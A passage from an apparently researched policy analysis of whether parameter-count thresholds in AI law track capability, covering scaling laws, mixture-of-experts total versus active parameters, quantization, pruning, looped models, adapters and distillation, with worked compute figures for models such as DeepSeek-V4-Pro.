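| Nemotron 3 Super | 120 billion total, 12 billion active | 25 trillion | 210 total, 2,100 active |

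Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, compared training tokens with parameter counts for 257 models whose developers report both. Among dense models, the median was about 6,800 tokens per parameter below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 between 1 and 10 billion, and 210 between 10 and 100 billion. For sparse models, the median was 1,640 tokens per active parameter.

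The median number of training tokens per parameter falls with size because developers want to run small models cheaply or on people's own devices, and because the supply of text doesn't grow with the model. At the median for its class, a 5-billion-parameter model processes 5.2 trillion tokens, and a 50-billion-parameter model processes 10.5 trillion. The larger model has ten times the parameters but only twice the tokens, so the training penalties of the two are closer than their sizes suggest.

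The amounts of text in the table also make the worked example practical. Trained on Qwen3's 35 trillion tokens, a model of about 17 billion parameters would match the 70-billion-parameter model at about a quarter of its size. Shrinking the model much further would run into a shortage of good text. Developers can repeat the text they have, but repeated text helps less than fresh text. In the fits by Huang and colleagues, four passes over the same data helped a 134-million-parameter model as much as 3.0 to 3.9 passes over fresh data.

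The benefit of additional training tokens also shrinks as training continues. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), a version of the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 trained on 210 billion tokens reached 94% of the benchmark performance of the released version, which was trained on 4 trillion. A developer who expects a billion users may still find the remaining 6% worth paying for.

### How far to trust the formula

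The formula predicts loss, but legislators care about what a model can do. Loss is a good guide to capability across models built and trained the same way. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models on the same kind of data and found that the average score on a broad set of tests followed the loss closely. When loss was already low, small improvements in it brought larger gains in the scores.

Parameter count becomes a less reliable guide to performance when a model's design changes. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3 7B with recurrent layers, keeping the model's size nearly the same. Attention layers let a transformer look back at earlier tokens, while recurrent layers carry a running summary forward. The new model needed 35% fewer tokens to reach the same loss and 49% fewer to reach the same MMLU score, so the size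 of the improvement depended heavily on the measure. At the end of the main training run, it was also ahead on mathematics but behind on code, scoring 17.1 against Olmo 3's 19.6.

The choice of data can matter more than model size or the number of tokens. The same study reports that Olmo 3 7B scored 23.3 in mathematics after its main training run and 59.8 after the next stage, in which it trained on selected material. That stage used fewer than 150 billion tokens, or less than 3% of the total. The parameter count stayed the same and D barely changed, so the formula would not predict a jump of that size.

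Better data and methods shift the constants too. Besiroglu and colleagues mention work by the Chinese company DeepSeek that found the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters to be lower for higher-quality data. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) puts the optimum for its small models at about 4.6 tokens per parameter instead of 20, and attributes the difference to data, architecture and the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. A table that equates a 30-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one therefore holds only for models trained with the same data and methods. A newer model can outperform an older one of the same size trained on the same number of tokens.

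The formula also extrapolates poorly. Hoffmann and colleagues trained almost all of their models on fewer than 100 tokens per parameter, and developers now go past 1,000. Sardana and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter model on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and larger models on up to 1,000. The loss kept falling throughout, but more slowly than fits to the shorter runs had predicted, so those fits overestimate the benefit of over-training. No single set of constants matched the longest runs of the smallest model.

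Even with the same data, the fitted constants depend on choices that have little to do with language models. The standard method starts the fitting software from 4,500 combinations of constants and keeps the best result. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) calls the boundaries and spacing of that grid "entirely heuristic". Huang and colleagues changed the formula itself and found that adding the two penalties left about three times as much error as letting the larger one dominate. In the version where the larger penalty dominates, extra tokens do little for a model with too few parameters.

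The floor is very sensitive to all this. In the standard formula, the smallest model that can match a compute-optimal one has a fixed fraction of its size, (β/(α + β))^(1/α). That fraction is 15% with the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, 10% with Hoffmann and colleagues' original ones, and less than 5% with the exponents that Sardana and colleagues got from all 47 of their models. The version from Huang and colleagues, worked out in the same way, gives about 22%, and Sardana and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by Harm de Vries of about 30%. The smallest model that could match a compute-optimal one with 70 billion parameters would therefore have between 3 billion and 21 billion, depending on the estimate.

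## Sparse models: experiments on total and active parameters

The loss formula describes dense models, but many of the largest open-weight models are sparse and use only a small share of their parameters on any one token. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), a study from the Chinese company Tencent, calls this design the consensus approach and says that scaling laws for dense models do not carry over to it. A sparse model's total parameter count is often more than twenty times its active count, the number of parameters it uses on each token.

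### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

The part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately is called the feed-forward network, and it holds about two thirds of a standard layer's parameters. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces it with many networks of the same kind, called experts. Each token then goes through four steps:

1. The token arrives as a list of numbers. A router, a small grid of parameters that trains along with everything else, turns the list into one score per expert.
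2. The software picks the few experts with the highest scores.
3. Those experts process the token. The rest do nothing.
4. The layer adds up the chosen experts' outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores.

*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) gives an example of a layer with 128 experts, of which each token uses four. The next token may use a different four, so a large batch of text can use all 128. Many designs also include a shared expert that every token uses.

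Routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) describes a common remedy, in which the software adds a small correction to each expert's score and adjusts it after every training step to favour experts that received too few tokens.

Total and active parameter counts can differ widely. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) gives the dimensions of one such layer in Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The layer has 896 experts of about 33 million parameters each, or 29.6 billion in total. Each token uses 16 experts, or 528 million parameters, which is 1.8% of the layer's total.

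Idle parameters take part in no multiplications, so training compute follows the active count:

C ≈ 6 × active parameters × D

Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, checked this shortcut against a detailed operation count that included attention. The ratio between the shortcut's estimate and the detailed count stayed close to one however sparse the model was. Running the router adds very little computation.

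### One sparse model beside its dense equivalents

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two models, lists 1.6 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active parameters for the larger one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek says it trained the model on more than 32 trillion tokens. At 32 trillion, the formula gives 6 × 49 × 10^9 × 32 × 10^12 = 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
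|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 32 trillion | 9.4 × 10^24 |
| Dense, same compute, same tokens | 49 billion | 49 billion | 32 trillion | 9.4 × 10^24 |
| Dense, same total size, same tokens | 1.6 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 32 trillion | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| Dense, same total size, same compute | 1.6 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 0.98 trillion | 9.4 × 10^24 |

A dense model with as many total parameters as DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take 33 times as much compute to train, putting it well past the American executive order's reporting threshold of 10^26. DeepSeek-V4-Pro itself comes out slightly below the EU's threshold of 10^25, which it would cross at 34 trillion training tokens. DeepSeek reports its token count as "more than" a given figure, so the actual count could put the model over the EU threshold, as could the compute spent after the main training run.

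The dense model in the last row would be trained on only 0.6 tokens per parameter. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts that its loss would be just 0.003 lower than that of the 49-billion-parameter model, though both models lie far outside the range of the runs used to fit the formula.

### What the idle parameters are worth

None of those dense models shows how good the sparse one is. Researchers have studied this by training sparse and dense models under controlled conditions.

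In an early large study, *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, Clark, de las Casas and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained 168 models, each on 130 billion tokens. The models covered six base sizes, three routing methods and between 2 and 512 experts. Adding experts lowered the loss at every size. To compare sparse and dense models on one scale, they defined a model's *effective parameter count* as the number of parameters a dense model would need to reach the same loss.

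Clark and colleagues fitted a formula for a sparse model's effective parameter count, the size of a dense model that would perform equally well. For a model that uses 1 billion parameters per token and has 64 experts in each routed layer, the formula gives about 3.1 billion with the best of their three routing methods. They routed every other feed-forward network, roughly a third of the base model, so this model would store about 22 billion parameters. Its total count is therefore about seven times its effective count, and its active count is about a third of it.

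The benefit shrank as models grew. At 10 billion active parameters the same formula gives a multiplier of about 2, and at 937 billion the benefit disappears. Clark and colleagues warned that these limits depended on the fixed training length of 130 billion tokens. Abnar and colleagues describe later work in which researchers varied the training length and the size of the experts and found that sparse models beat dense ones at every compute budget.

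*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro et al., 2025) compares three models with the same total of 1.1 billion parameters and the same training compute. One was dense. The others had two and four experts per layer, and each token used only one expert per layer, so 709 million and 426 million parameters were active. The sparse models needed less compute per token, so they trained on more tokens. Both reached a lower loss than the dense model, even when the dense model trained well past its compute-optimal length. A threshold based on total parameters would have treated all three the same.

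The study's formula, fitted to more than 280 runs, can also be used in reverse, to calculate how large models with different numbers of experts must be to reach the same loss. The table starts from the best 32-expert model that can be trained with 10^20 FLOP and lists, for each other number of experts, the model that matches its loss with the least compute.

| Experts per layer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute, relative |
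|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 12 billion | 0.67 billion | 25 billion | 1 |
| 8 | 6.9 billion | 1.3 billion | 21 billion | 1.6 |
| 4 | 5.1 billion | 1.8 billion | 19 billion | 2.1 |
| 1 (dense) | 3.0 billion | 3.0 billion | 16 billion | 2.9 |

All four models are equally good according to the formula, but ranking them by total parameters gives the reverse of ranking them by active parameters. The top rows go slightly beyond the range of the experiments, where the largest model had 5 billion total parameters.

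So extra total parameters do help at fixed compute. Here, storing 12 billion parameters instead of 3 billion saves about two thirds of the training compute. Ludziejewski and colleagues used full-sized experts, and smaller ones seem to do better. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) describes a sparse model with 17.5 billion parameters, designed using results from more than 300 trained models, that was over seven times as compute-efficient as its dense equivalent.

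Extrapolating Clark and colleagues' formula, with 64 experts, to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters gives a dense equivalent of about 80 billion parameters. The ratio in the table, 3.0 to 0.67, gives about 220 billion. I wouldn't rely on either figure at that scale, but both are far below the model's 1.6 trillion total parameters.

### The best case for counting the total

*Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) provides the strongest evidence in favour of total parameters. It reports how well parameter counts predicted the loss of sparse models trained on a fixed number of tokens. The total count alone achieved a fit of 0.926, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.641 for the active count alone. Using the total together with the degree of sparsity raised the fit to 0.983.

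Among sparse models with the same training, the one with more total parameters is usually better, and the total count is a better guide to quality than the active count. This gives some support to a threshold on total parameters, but a law has to sort models trained on different numbers of tokens.

Abnar and colleagues instead fixed compute, at budgets from 3 × 10^19 to 10^21 FLOP, and varied the share of idle experts from none to 98%. When they let total size vary freely, sparser models did better at every budget, and the best ones had more total parameters but fewer active ones. At each level of sparsity there was still a best total size, as there is for dense models.

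With total parameters also held fixed, loss fell and then rose as sparsity increased. Too little sparsity wasted compute, while too much left too few parameters active on each token. The best level of sparsity rose with model size and fell with compute budget. Below about 500 million total parameters, dense models usually had lower loss.

Sarkar and colleagues, at Amazon, repeated the free-size experiment with models of up to 79 billion total parameters. Loss again fell as sparsity rose, up to the highest level they tested, about 98% idle. But sparse models spend more time moving data between chips, and on 512 GPUs their sparsest design took 1.7 times as long per useful operation as their densest. With a fixed number of machines and days, the best design was therefore somewhat less sparse than the compute formula recommends. They also found that splitting experts into smaller pieces, up to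 a four-way split, lowered the loss even when total parameters, sparsity and training tokens stayed the same. Two models with the same total and active parameter counts can thus differ in quality.

Loss does not fully predict what sparse models can do either. On most of Abnar and colleagues' tests, models with equal loss scored about equally regardless of sparsity, but sparser models did worse on reading comprehension. They also cite a 2024 study by Jelassi and others in which extra experts improved memorisation more than reasoning.

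A newer DeepSeek model fits that pattern in part. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model's base version matches that of V4-Pro on knowledge, reasoning and coding, with a third of the total parameters and a quarter of the active ones. DeepSeek credits better training data as well as the design, so this is not a controlled comparison. The finished model still trails much larger ones on scientific tasks that demand expert knowledge. If stored parameters mainly hold knowledge, a high total may be a better indicator of what a model knows than of how well it can use that knowledge. The count would then be somewhat relevant to misuse that depends on specialist knowledge, though the evidence for this is thin.

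### Which number does a rule mean?

In *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, Chang (2026) reports on the race past a trillion parameters and calls parameters "a primary measure of an AI's capabilities". If a rule sets a parameter threshold without specifying total or active parameters, a sparse model can fall above or below it depending on which are counted. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from a South Korean government project, provides another example.

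| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Total ÷ active |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 22 |

A threshold of 100 billion parameters would cover all four models if the rule counted total parameters, and none if it counted active ones. Biden's executive order had a similar ambiguity. It required a model to contain "at least tens of billions" of parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Flash clearly meets that requirement by its total count, but by its active count it does so only if "tens" starts at ten. The word "contain" favours the total count, but the order's drafters did not settle the point.

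Specifying "total" or "active" parameters in a threshold would remove most of the ambiguity, but not all of it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters in its main network and another 196 billion in a lookup memory called Engram, so its total is 552 or 748 billion, depending on whether Engram is counted. It also has two active counts, because it activates 16 billion parameters per token when writing and 8 billion when reading. Whether embeddings are counted makes a smaller difference. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 3.31 billion active parameters for one model under Nvidia's convention, which excludes input embeddings, and 3.75 billion with them included.

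The total parameter count is easier to use for enforcement, because the active count also depends on how many experts the software selects per token, a design setting that can't be determined from the file size. But a legislator who wanted a stand-in for compute would have to use the active count.

### Moving either number

A developer who wants to stay under a limit on total parameters can build the model with fewer experts and train it with more compute. In the equal-loss table, going from 32 experts to four cuts the total by more than half and takes about twice the compute. Going to a dense model cuts it by three quarters and takes 2.9 times the compute. Over-training could reduce the total further. Predicted quality stays the same, but the model takes more compute to run because the active count rises more than fourfold.

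To get under a limit on *active* parameters, a developer instead adds experts. This takes more memory and slows communication between chips, but it requires less training compute. Developers already do this for reasons unrelated to regulation. A.X K2 has 256 routed experts per layer, up from 192 in the previous model, while the active count stayed at 33 billion. Based on the published layer dimensions, that change alone added roughly 165 billion stored parameters. In Tencent's 446 controlled experiments, the best active share fell as total size grew, which suggests that more developers will add experts this way.

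The supply of text is the main constraint that could slow this down, because sparse models do best with more tokens per active parameter. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models overfit more than dense ones when trained on repeated data, meaning they learn the particular texts at the expense of general patterns. A developer who has run out of fresh text therefore gets less from each added expert.

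Developers who add experts to lower the active parameter count also make the model file larger, which anyone with the weights can see. Cutting experts to lower the total count increases training compute, so pairing the parameter threshold with a compute threshold would catch some of the developers who tried it. Without a compute threshold, a limit on total parameters is easiest to evade for companies with compute to spare, which are the companies that laws on advanced AI are mostly meant to regulate.

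## Quantization, pruning and reused weights: experiments on how much one parameter holds

Total and active parameter counts weigh every parameter equally. But a developer can store a parameter in 16 bits or 2, delete it after training, or use it several times on the same token, and each choice changes the average capability per parameter.

### Quantization and who can run a model

Quantization means storing a model's weights, or computing with them, using fewer bits for each. Most developers train in a 16-bit format, which has 65,536 codes per weight, while 4 bits allow only 16. In a typical scheme, the software splits the weights into blocks of 64, gives each block its own scale, and rounds every weight to the nearest of the 16 levels on that scale. Anyone who has a trained model's weights can do this without retraining it.

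Meta's Llama 3.1 70B takes about 140 GB at 16 bits per weight, according to *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026), so it needs at least two data-centre chips with 80 GB of memory each. At 4 bits, the same 70 billion parameters take 35 GB and fit on one chip.

A parameter threshold therefore misses quantization's main effect, which is to change who can run the model. In *NariQ*, Kim (2026) shrank Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B from 55.6 GB to 10.1 GB, small enough for consumer graphics cards. If a model's weights are open, this means more people could misuse it. Quantization also makes very large models harder to spot. A model with two trillion parameters takes up one terabyte at 4 bits instead of four terabytes at 16 bits, and file size alone does not reveal which precision the owner used. The European Commission's measure of training compute has a similar flaw, since it counts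 operations of any precision alike.

### What models lose at each bit width

The 16-bit and 4-bit versions of a model perform nearly the same on standard benchmarks, which is a reason to treat them as equal. In *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (2024), quantized versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters kept about 99% of the 16-bit scores on average. In *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026), 8-bit versions of several mid-size models stayed within 0.8 points of the originals on MMLU. The 4-bit versions lost 0.4 to 1.4 points on MMLU and up to about 4 points on a set of school mathematics problems.

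Below 4 bits, the loss depends heavily on the model and the rounding method. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) tested models that write out long chains of steps before answering. The table gives the models' average scores on six reasoning benchmarks for two common rounding methods, AWQ and GPTQ.

| Model | 16 bits | 4 bits, AWQ | 4 bits, GPTQ | 3 bits, AWQ | 3 bits, GPTQ |
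|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B (sparse) | 74.8 | 74.1 | 74.6 | 68.4 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 | 73.2 | 71.6 | 45.7 | 67.1 |

No benchmark had more than 100 questions, so differences of a point or two mean little. But the small model clearly got worse at 3 bits, even though its average on three general benchmarks fell by only about 3 points. With AWQ at 3 bits, its chains of reasoning also became nearly four times as long.

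Simple rounding to 2 bits severely damages a model's performance. In *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model averaged 61.2 across eight tests at 4 bits, 55.5 at 3 bits and 41.6 at 2 bits.

Standard benchmarks can also miss performance losses on long, hard tasks. Kim cites an earlier 3-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B that scored 96.9% on AIME, a competition mathematics exam, against 97.7% for the 16-bit model. The 3-bit version solved only 63% as many tasks as the 16-bit model on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark whose average task takes an AI agent about 150 tool calls and 50 minutes.

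Kim then tried to close the gap without adding bits. Many quantization methods adjust their rounding using short passages of web text. Kim instead used mostly text the 16-bit model had written while working as an agent, and gave more bits to the parts of the model where errors did the most harm. Every version in the table has 27 billion parameters.

| Bits per weight | File size | DeepSWE tasks solved, of 113 | AIME score |
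|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 55.6 GB | 44 | 97.7% |
| 3.0 | 10.1 GB | 47 | 98.3% |
| 2.5 | 8.4 GB | 46 | 96.5% |
| 2.0 | 6.8 GB | 33 | 86.0% |

Each task got one attempt, so a lead of three tasks is noise. The earlier 3-bit model also ran in a different test set-up. Still, much of the earlier loss seems to have come from the compression method. A regulator who tests a quantized model and finds it weak can't assume that the next compressed version of the same weights will be weak too.

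Other evidence on agents is mixed. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) found no statistically significant loss at 4 bits for four coding models on competition problems, though the largest model's accuracy fell from 13.9% to about 11%, a drop that only just missed significance in one analysis. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites a study in which 4-bit models lost only 1% to 3% on tool use but 10% to 15% on real-world applications. The misuse that worries legislators, such as a sustained cyberattack, resembles long agent tasks more than exams, and results vary most on those tasks.

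### Low precision as a smaller model

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, expressed the cost of low precision in parameters. They trained 465 small models at 3 to 16 bits and replaced N in the size penalty of the loss formula with an effective count:

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

P is the number of bits per weight, and γ is a constant that researchers estimate from the runs. Each extra bit adds less than the one before.

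In *1-Bit Wonder*, Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026) fitted the same formula to models of up to 3.9 billion parameters and got a γ of about 3.3 for their better rounding method. At that value, a weight counts for 0.99 of a parameter at 16 bits, 0.72 at 4 bits and 0.31 at 1 bit. The 4-bit and 1-bit figures include an extra quarter of a bit per weight for the scales. All three figures apply to models trained with rounded weights almost from the start, which lets the weights adapt to the rounding.

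Maskey and colleagues then trained three models that each need about 7.8 GB of memory. The effective counts in the table come from their formula.

| Parameters | Bits per weight | Effective parameters | MMLU | MBPP (coding) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 16 | 4.0 billion | 33.2 | 19.0 | 27.9 |
| 12 billion | 4 | 8.7 billion | 50.9 | 26.4 | 48.5 |
| 31 billion | 1 | 9.7 billion | 51.6 | 30.0 | 45.3 |

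The 1-bit model has more than twice as many parameters as the 4-bit model but performs only about as well, as the effective counts would suggest. Both low-bit models were still trained with high-precision arithmetic, so training 31 billion parameters takes nearly eight times as much compute as training 4 billion on the same text.

A law based on the effective count would need a rate for converting bits into parameters, and researchers disagree on that rate. Kumar and colleagues calculated that 7 to 8 bits make the best use of training compute, and that going below 4 bits would require a model more than four times as large to reach the same loss. *QuEST* (2025), which uses a more stable training method, puts the best precision at around 4 bits. Maskey and colleagues, who held memory fixed instead of compute, favour 1 bit. The rate may also depend on the number format. According to the theory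 in *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026), rounding to integers reduces a model's effective size, while rounding to floating-point numbers preserves it.

A threshold on total bits would be worse than one on parameter count, because a developer could quantize a finished model from 16 bits per parameter to 4 and cut the total by about three quarters, with hardly any loss on most tests.

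Kumar and colleagues also found that quantizing a finished model harms it more if it was trained on more tokens per parameter. They tentatively suggest that longer training packs more information into each weight, so the same rounding error destroys more. In some runs, extra training made the quantized model worse. The results from Lian and colleagues fit this pattern. Alibaba trained all its Qwen3 models on about the same amount of text, so the smaller ones got more tokens per parameter, and the smallest one tested lost the most at 3 bits, though the models differ in other ways too. If the pattern holds at larger scale, the over-trained models that fall below a parameter threshold are also the hardest to shrink in memory without losing quality.

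### Pruning after training

Unlike quantization, pruning lowers the parameter count. In *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, Song and Zheng (2026) started from Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a sparse model with 3 billion active parameters. They scored its experts on sample text and deleted half of them without retraining the model. They then gave the original and pruned models up to 2,048 attempts at each mathematics problem and 512 at each coding problem.

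The pruned model had 18.54 billion parameters and kept 92.8% of the original's accuracy on a single attempt. Counting all its attempts, it solved as many problems as the original. Song and Zheng also halved the width of the feed-forward networks to make a version with 18.49 billion parameters. With the same number of attempts, that model solved fewer than half as many problems as the original. Deleting experts barely changes the number of active parameters, while narrowing the networks cut it to 2.38 billion, which probably explains much of the difference.

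Deeper pruning hurt performance far more. With 80% of its experts removed, the model needed 1,319 attempts per AIME problem to reach the level the original reached with 20.

Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, pruned the same model but used mostly coding text to choose which experts to keep. Jha counts 36.0 billion parameters before halving the experts and 19.0 billion after, slightly more than Song and Zheng, presumably because the two studies include different parts of the model. The score on one coding benchmark went from 89.0% to 89.6%, which is no real change, and on another it fell from 77.2% to 72.8%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, more than doubled on general chat.

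If the "tens of billions" of parameters in Biden's executive order started at 20 billion, the original model would have met the size condition and Jha's version would not. Jha's version writes code about as well as the original, and someone who wants help breaking into a computer system would have little need for the conversational skill it lost.

Yet Jha also found that pruning is usually a poor way to save memory. Quantizing the whole model to the same file size worked as well or better, unless that required fewer than 3 bits per weight. So a developer who wants a model to fit on a laptop will normally quantize it. Maldonado's article for the Center for Data Innovation, *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, lists quantization and pruning as ways to get a smaller model that inherits much of a larger one's behaviour. Of the two, only pruning reduces the parameter count,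 so a law with a parameter threshold would give developers a reason to prune that they otherwise mostly lack.

Pruning needs careful testing, which gives some protection against casual evasion. In Jha's tests, the rule for choosing experts that worked best on the Alibaba model trailed another rule by 12.8 points on a Google model. Lim, Yoo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Unlocking Structured Pruning for Reasoning Language Models via Attention-Preserving MLP Trimming* that existing methods can make performance collapse on long reasoning tasks such as AIME. Their method spares the attention layers and scored up to 21.4 points higher on average than an earlier one.

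### Should zeroed weights count?

Some pruning methods set individual weights to zero but keep the weight arrays the same size. *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations* (2025) describes a version that zeroes a fixed share of the weights in every small group. Zeroed weights add nothing to the sums a model computes, which is a reason to leave them out of the parameter count.

If a rule excluded zeros, quantizing a model would also lower its parameter count. Rounding turns many small weights into zero, and in some low-bit models every weight is −1, 0 or 1. Those zeros are part of what the model learned. Counting every position in the arrays, including zeros, is more workable, and anyone can check the count from the dimensions alone. But a model with half its weights set to zero would still count as twice the size of an identical one whose file stores only the non-zero weights and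 their positions.

### Loops, adapters and "effective" sizes

A looped model runs some of its layers several times on each token. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 models that each perform 20 layers of computation per token. One design has eight distinct layers, four of which run four times. The effective parameter count in their formula is:

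N_eff = N_once + r^0.46 × N_loop

N_once is the number of parameters the model uses once per token, N_loop is the number it reuses, and r is the number of passes. Four passes through a block of layers are worth about 1.9 separate blocks (4^0.46). A looped model with 410 million parameters matched an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary model with 1 billion. Looping therefore reduced the parameter count by 29% but took about 1.7 times the compute. The compute formula has to count every pass, or it will badly underestimate the total. These models were small, as were those in *Parcae* (2026), a second study of looping. The exponent also depends on the model's design, since changing the connections between passes raised it from 0.46 to 0.65.

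An adapter is a small set of extra parameters trained on top of a finished model while the model's own weights stay fixed. In the common LoRA design, a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights (16.8 million) gets two 4,096 by 16 grids, which add 131,000 parameters, or 0.8%. Multiplying the two smaller grids together gives a full-size grid of corrections. If the developer adds these to the original weights, the parameter count returns to its original value, but the model behaves differently from the original. Developers often publish an adapter as a separate file, so a rule has to count it together with the model it modifies.

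Some companies label their models with a parameter count smaller than the number stored. Google's *Gemma 3n model overview* explains that the "E" in names such as E2B stands for "effective" parameters. E2B loads more than 5 billion parameters in standard use, but it can run with 1.91 billion in working memory if the software skips the parameters for images and sound and keeps the per-layer embeddings in ordinary storage. These embeddings are tables that give each layer its own short list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The larger E4B, with 8 billion parameters in total, contains E2B, so a single file holds two models of different sizes.

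For the newer Gemma 4 E2B, Google DeepMind lists 2.3 billion effective parameters and 5.1 billion with embeddings. Embeddings make up more than half of this model, but were a small share of GPT-2. No current legal threshold falls between 2.3 and 5.1 billion, but the same ambiguity could matter for the Chinese draft. If a developer advertised 1.9 trillion effective parameters and stored another 300 billion in lookup tables, the size test as the press has reported it would not make clear whether the draft covered the model.

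## Distillation: experiments on moving capability into smaller models

In distillation, a developer trains a second, usually smaller model, called the student, on the outputs of a large one, called the teacher. The teacher stays unchanged, whereas quantization and pruning shrink the finished model itself. Only the student's own parameters count when a regulator compares it with a size threshold.

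### What passes from teacher to student

In ordinary training, each token has one right answer, so after "The capital of Australia is", the target is 100% for "Canberra" and 0% for everything else. In the classic form of distillation, the target is the set of probabilities the teacher model gives to every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 90% for "Canberra", 6% for "Sydney" and a little for each of the others. *Knowledge Distillation from Large Reasoning Models to Compact Student Models* (2026) traces the method to Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, who showed that a small network could approximate a group of larger ones this way.

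Matching probabilities requires access to the teacher's numerical output, which companies have for their own models and for open-weight ones. A simpler method, available to anyone who can send a model questions, is to collect its written answers and train the student on them like any other text. If the teacher works through a problem before answering, the developer can include those steps, called a reasoning trace, and the student learns to write them out too.

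In on-policy distillation, the student model writes an attempt and the teacher model supplies its own probabilities for each token, so the training covers mistakes the student actually makes. Tang and Yang (2026) note in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* that the developers of Gemini and Qwen use this method.

According to *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), researchers don't agree on why a student learns more from a teacher than from the same amount of raw text. One explanation is that the teacher's probabilities carry more information per token. A student can learn from them that "Sydney" is a more sensible mistake than "banana", which it would otherwise have to work out from many similar sentences. Another explanation is that the probabilities smooth out the accidents of one writer's word choice. Enric Boix-Adsera has also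 proved that learning from a teacher can take fewer examples than learning from bare answers. The reason is probably simpler for reasoning traces. DeepSeek notes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that answers written by people often leave out the steps of reflecting and checking, so raw text contains few examples of them to imitate.

### A scaling law for distillation

Busbridge and colleagues, at Apple and the University of Oxford, ran what they believe is the largest controlled study of distillation. They trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and their students learned from the teacher's probabilities alone. In some runs they kept the teacher fixed and varied the student's size and training length. In others they kept the student fixed and varied the teacher. Their formula predicted the student's loss to within about 1%:

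L_S = L_T + k × (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

L_S and L_T are the losses of the student and teacher, N_S is the student's parameter count, and D_S is the number of tokens the student trains on. The formula resembles the one for ordinary training, with the teacher's loss in place of the ideal model's. The factor k is larger when the teacher is much better than the student could become on its own.

The teacher's size does not appear in the formula. Busbridge and colleagues found that two teachers with the same loss produce equally good students, however many parameters each has. Because k rises as the teacher improves, a better teacher eventually produces a worse student, an effect they call the capacity gap.

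For a modest number of tokens, distillation gave a lower loss than ordinary training. With enough tokens, ordinary training caught up, though this took more tokens for larger students. Even with unlimited data and the best possible teacher, distillation ended at the same loss as ordinary training, so it doesn't lower the minimum loss for a model of a given size. It gets a small model close to that minimum with fewer tokens than over-training.

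How much cheaper depends on whether the teacher already exists. The total compute is roughly:

6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

Distillation uses compute for the student's training, the teacher's forward passes over the student's text, and the teacher's own training. Suppose a dense teacher with 70 billion parameters was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and a student with 8 billion parameters trains on 1 trillion. The student's training takes 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, the teacher's forward passes 1.4 × 10^23 and the teacher's training 5.9 × 10^23. If the teacher already exists, making the student takes about a third as much compute as training the teacher did. Busbridge and colleagues found that a developer who has to train a teacher just to make one student would do better to train the student without one, but companies that sell access to a large model already have a teacher.

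### The students of DeepSeek-R1

The law describes students trained from scratch, but in January 2025 DeepSeek started with existing Qwen and Llama models. It used its reasoning model R1, which has 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters, to write 800,000 samples, then fine-tuned those models (trained them a little further) on the samples.

DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model without a teacher, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The table gives the percentage of problems that each model solved in one attempt. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions with four options each, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

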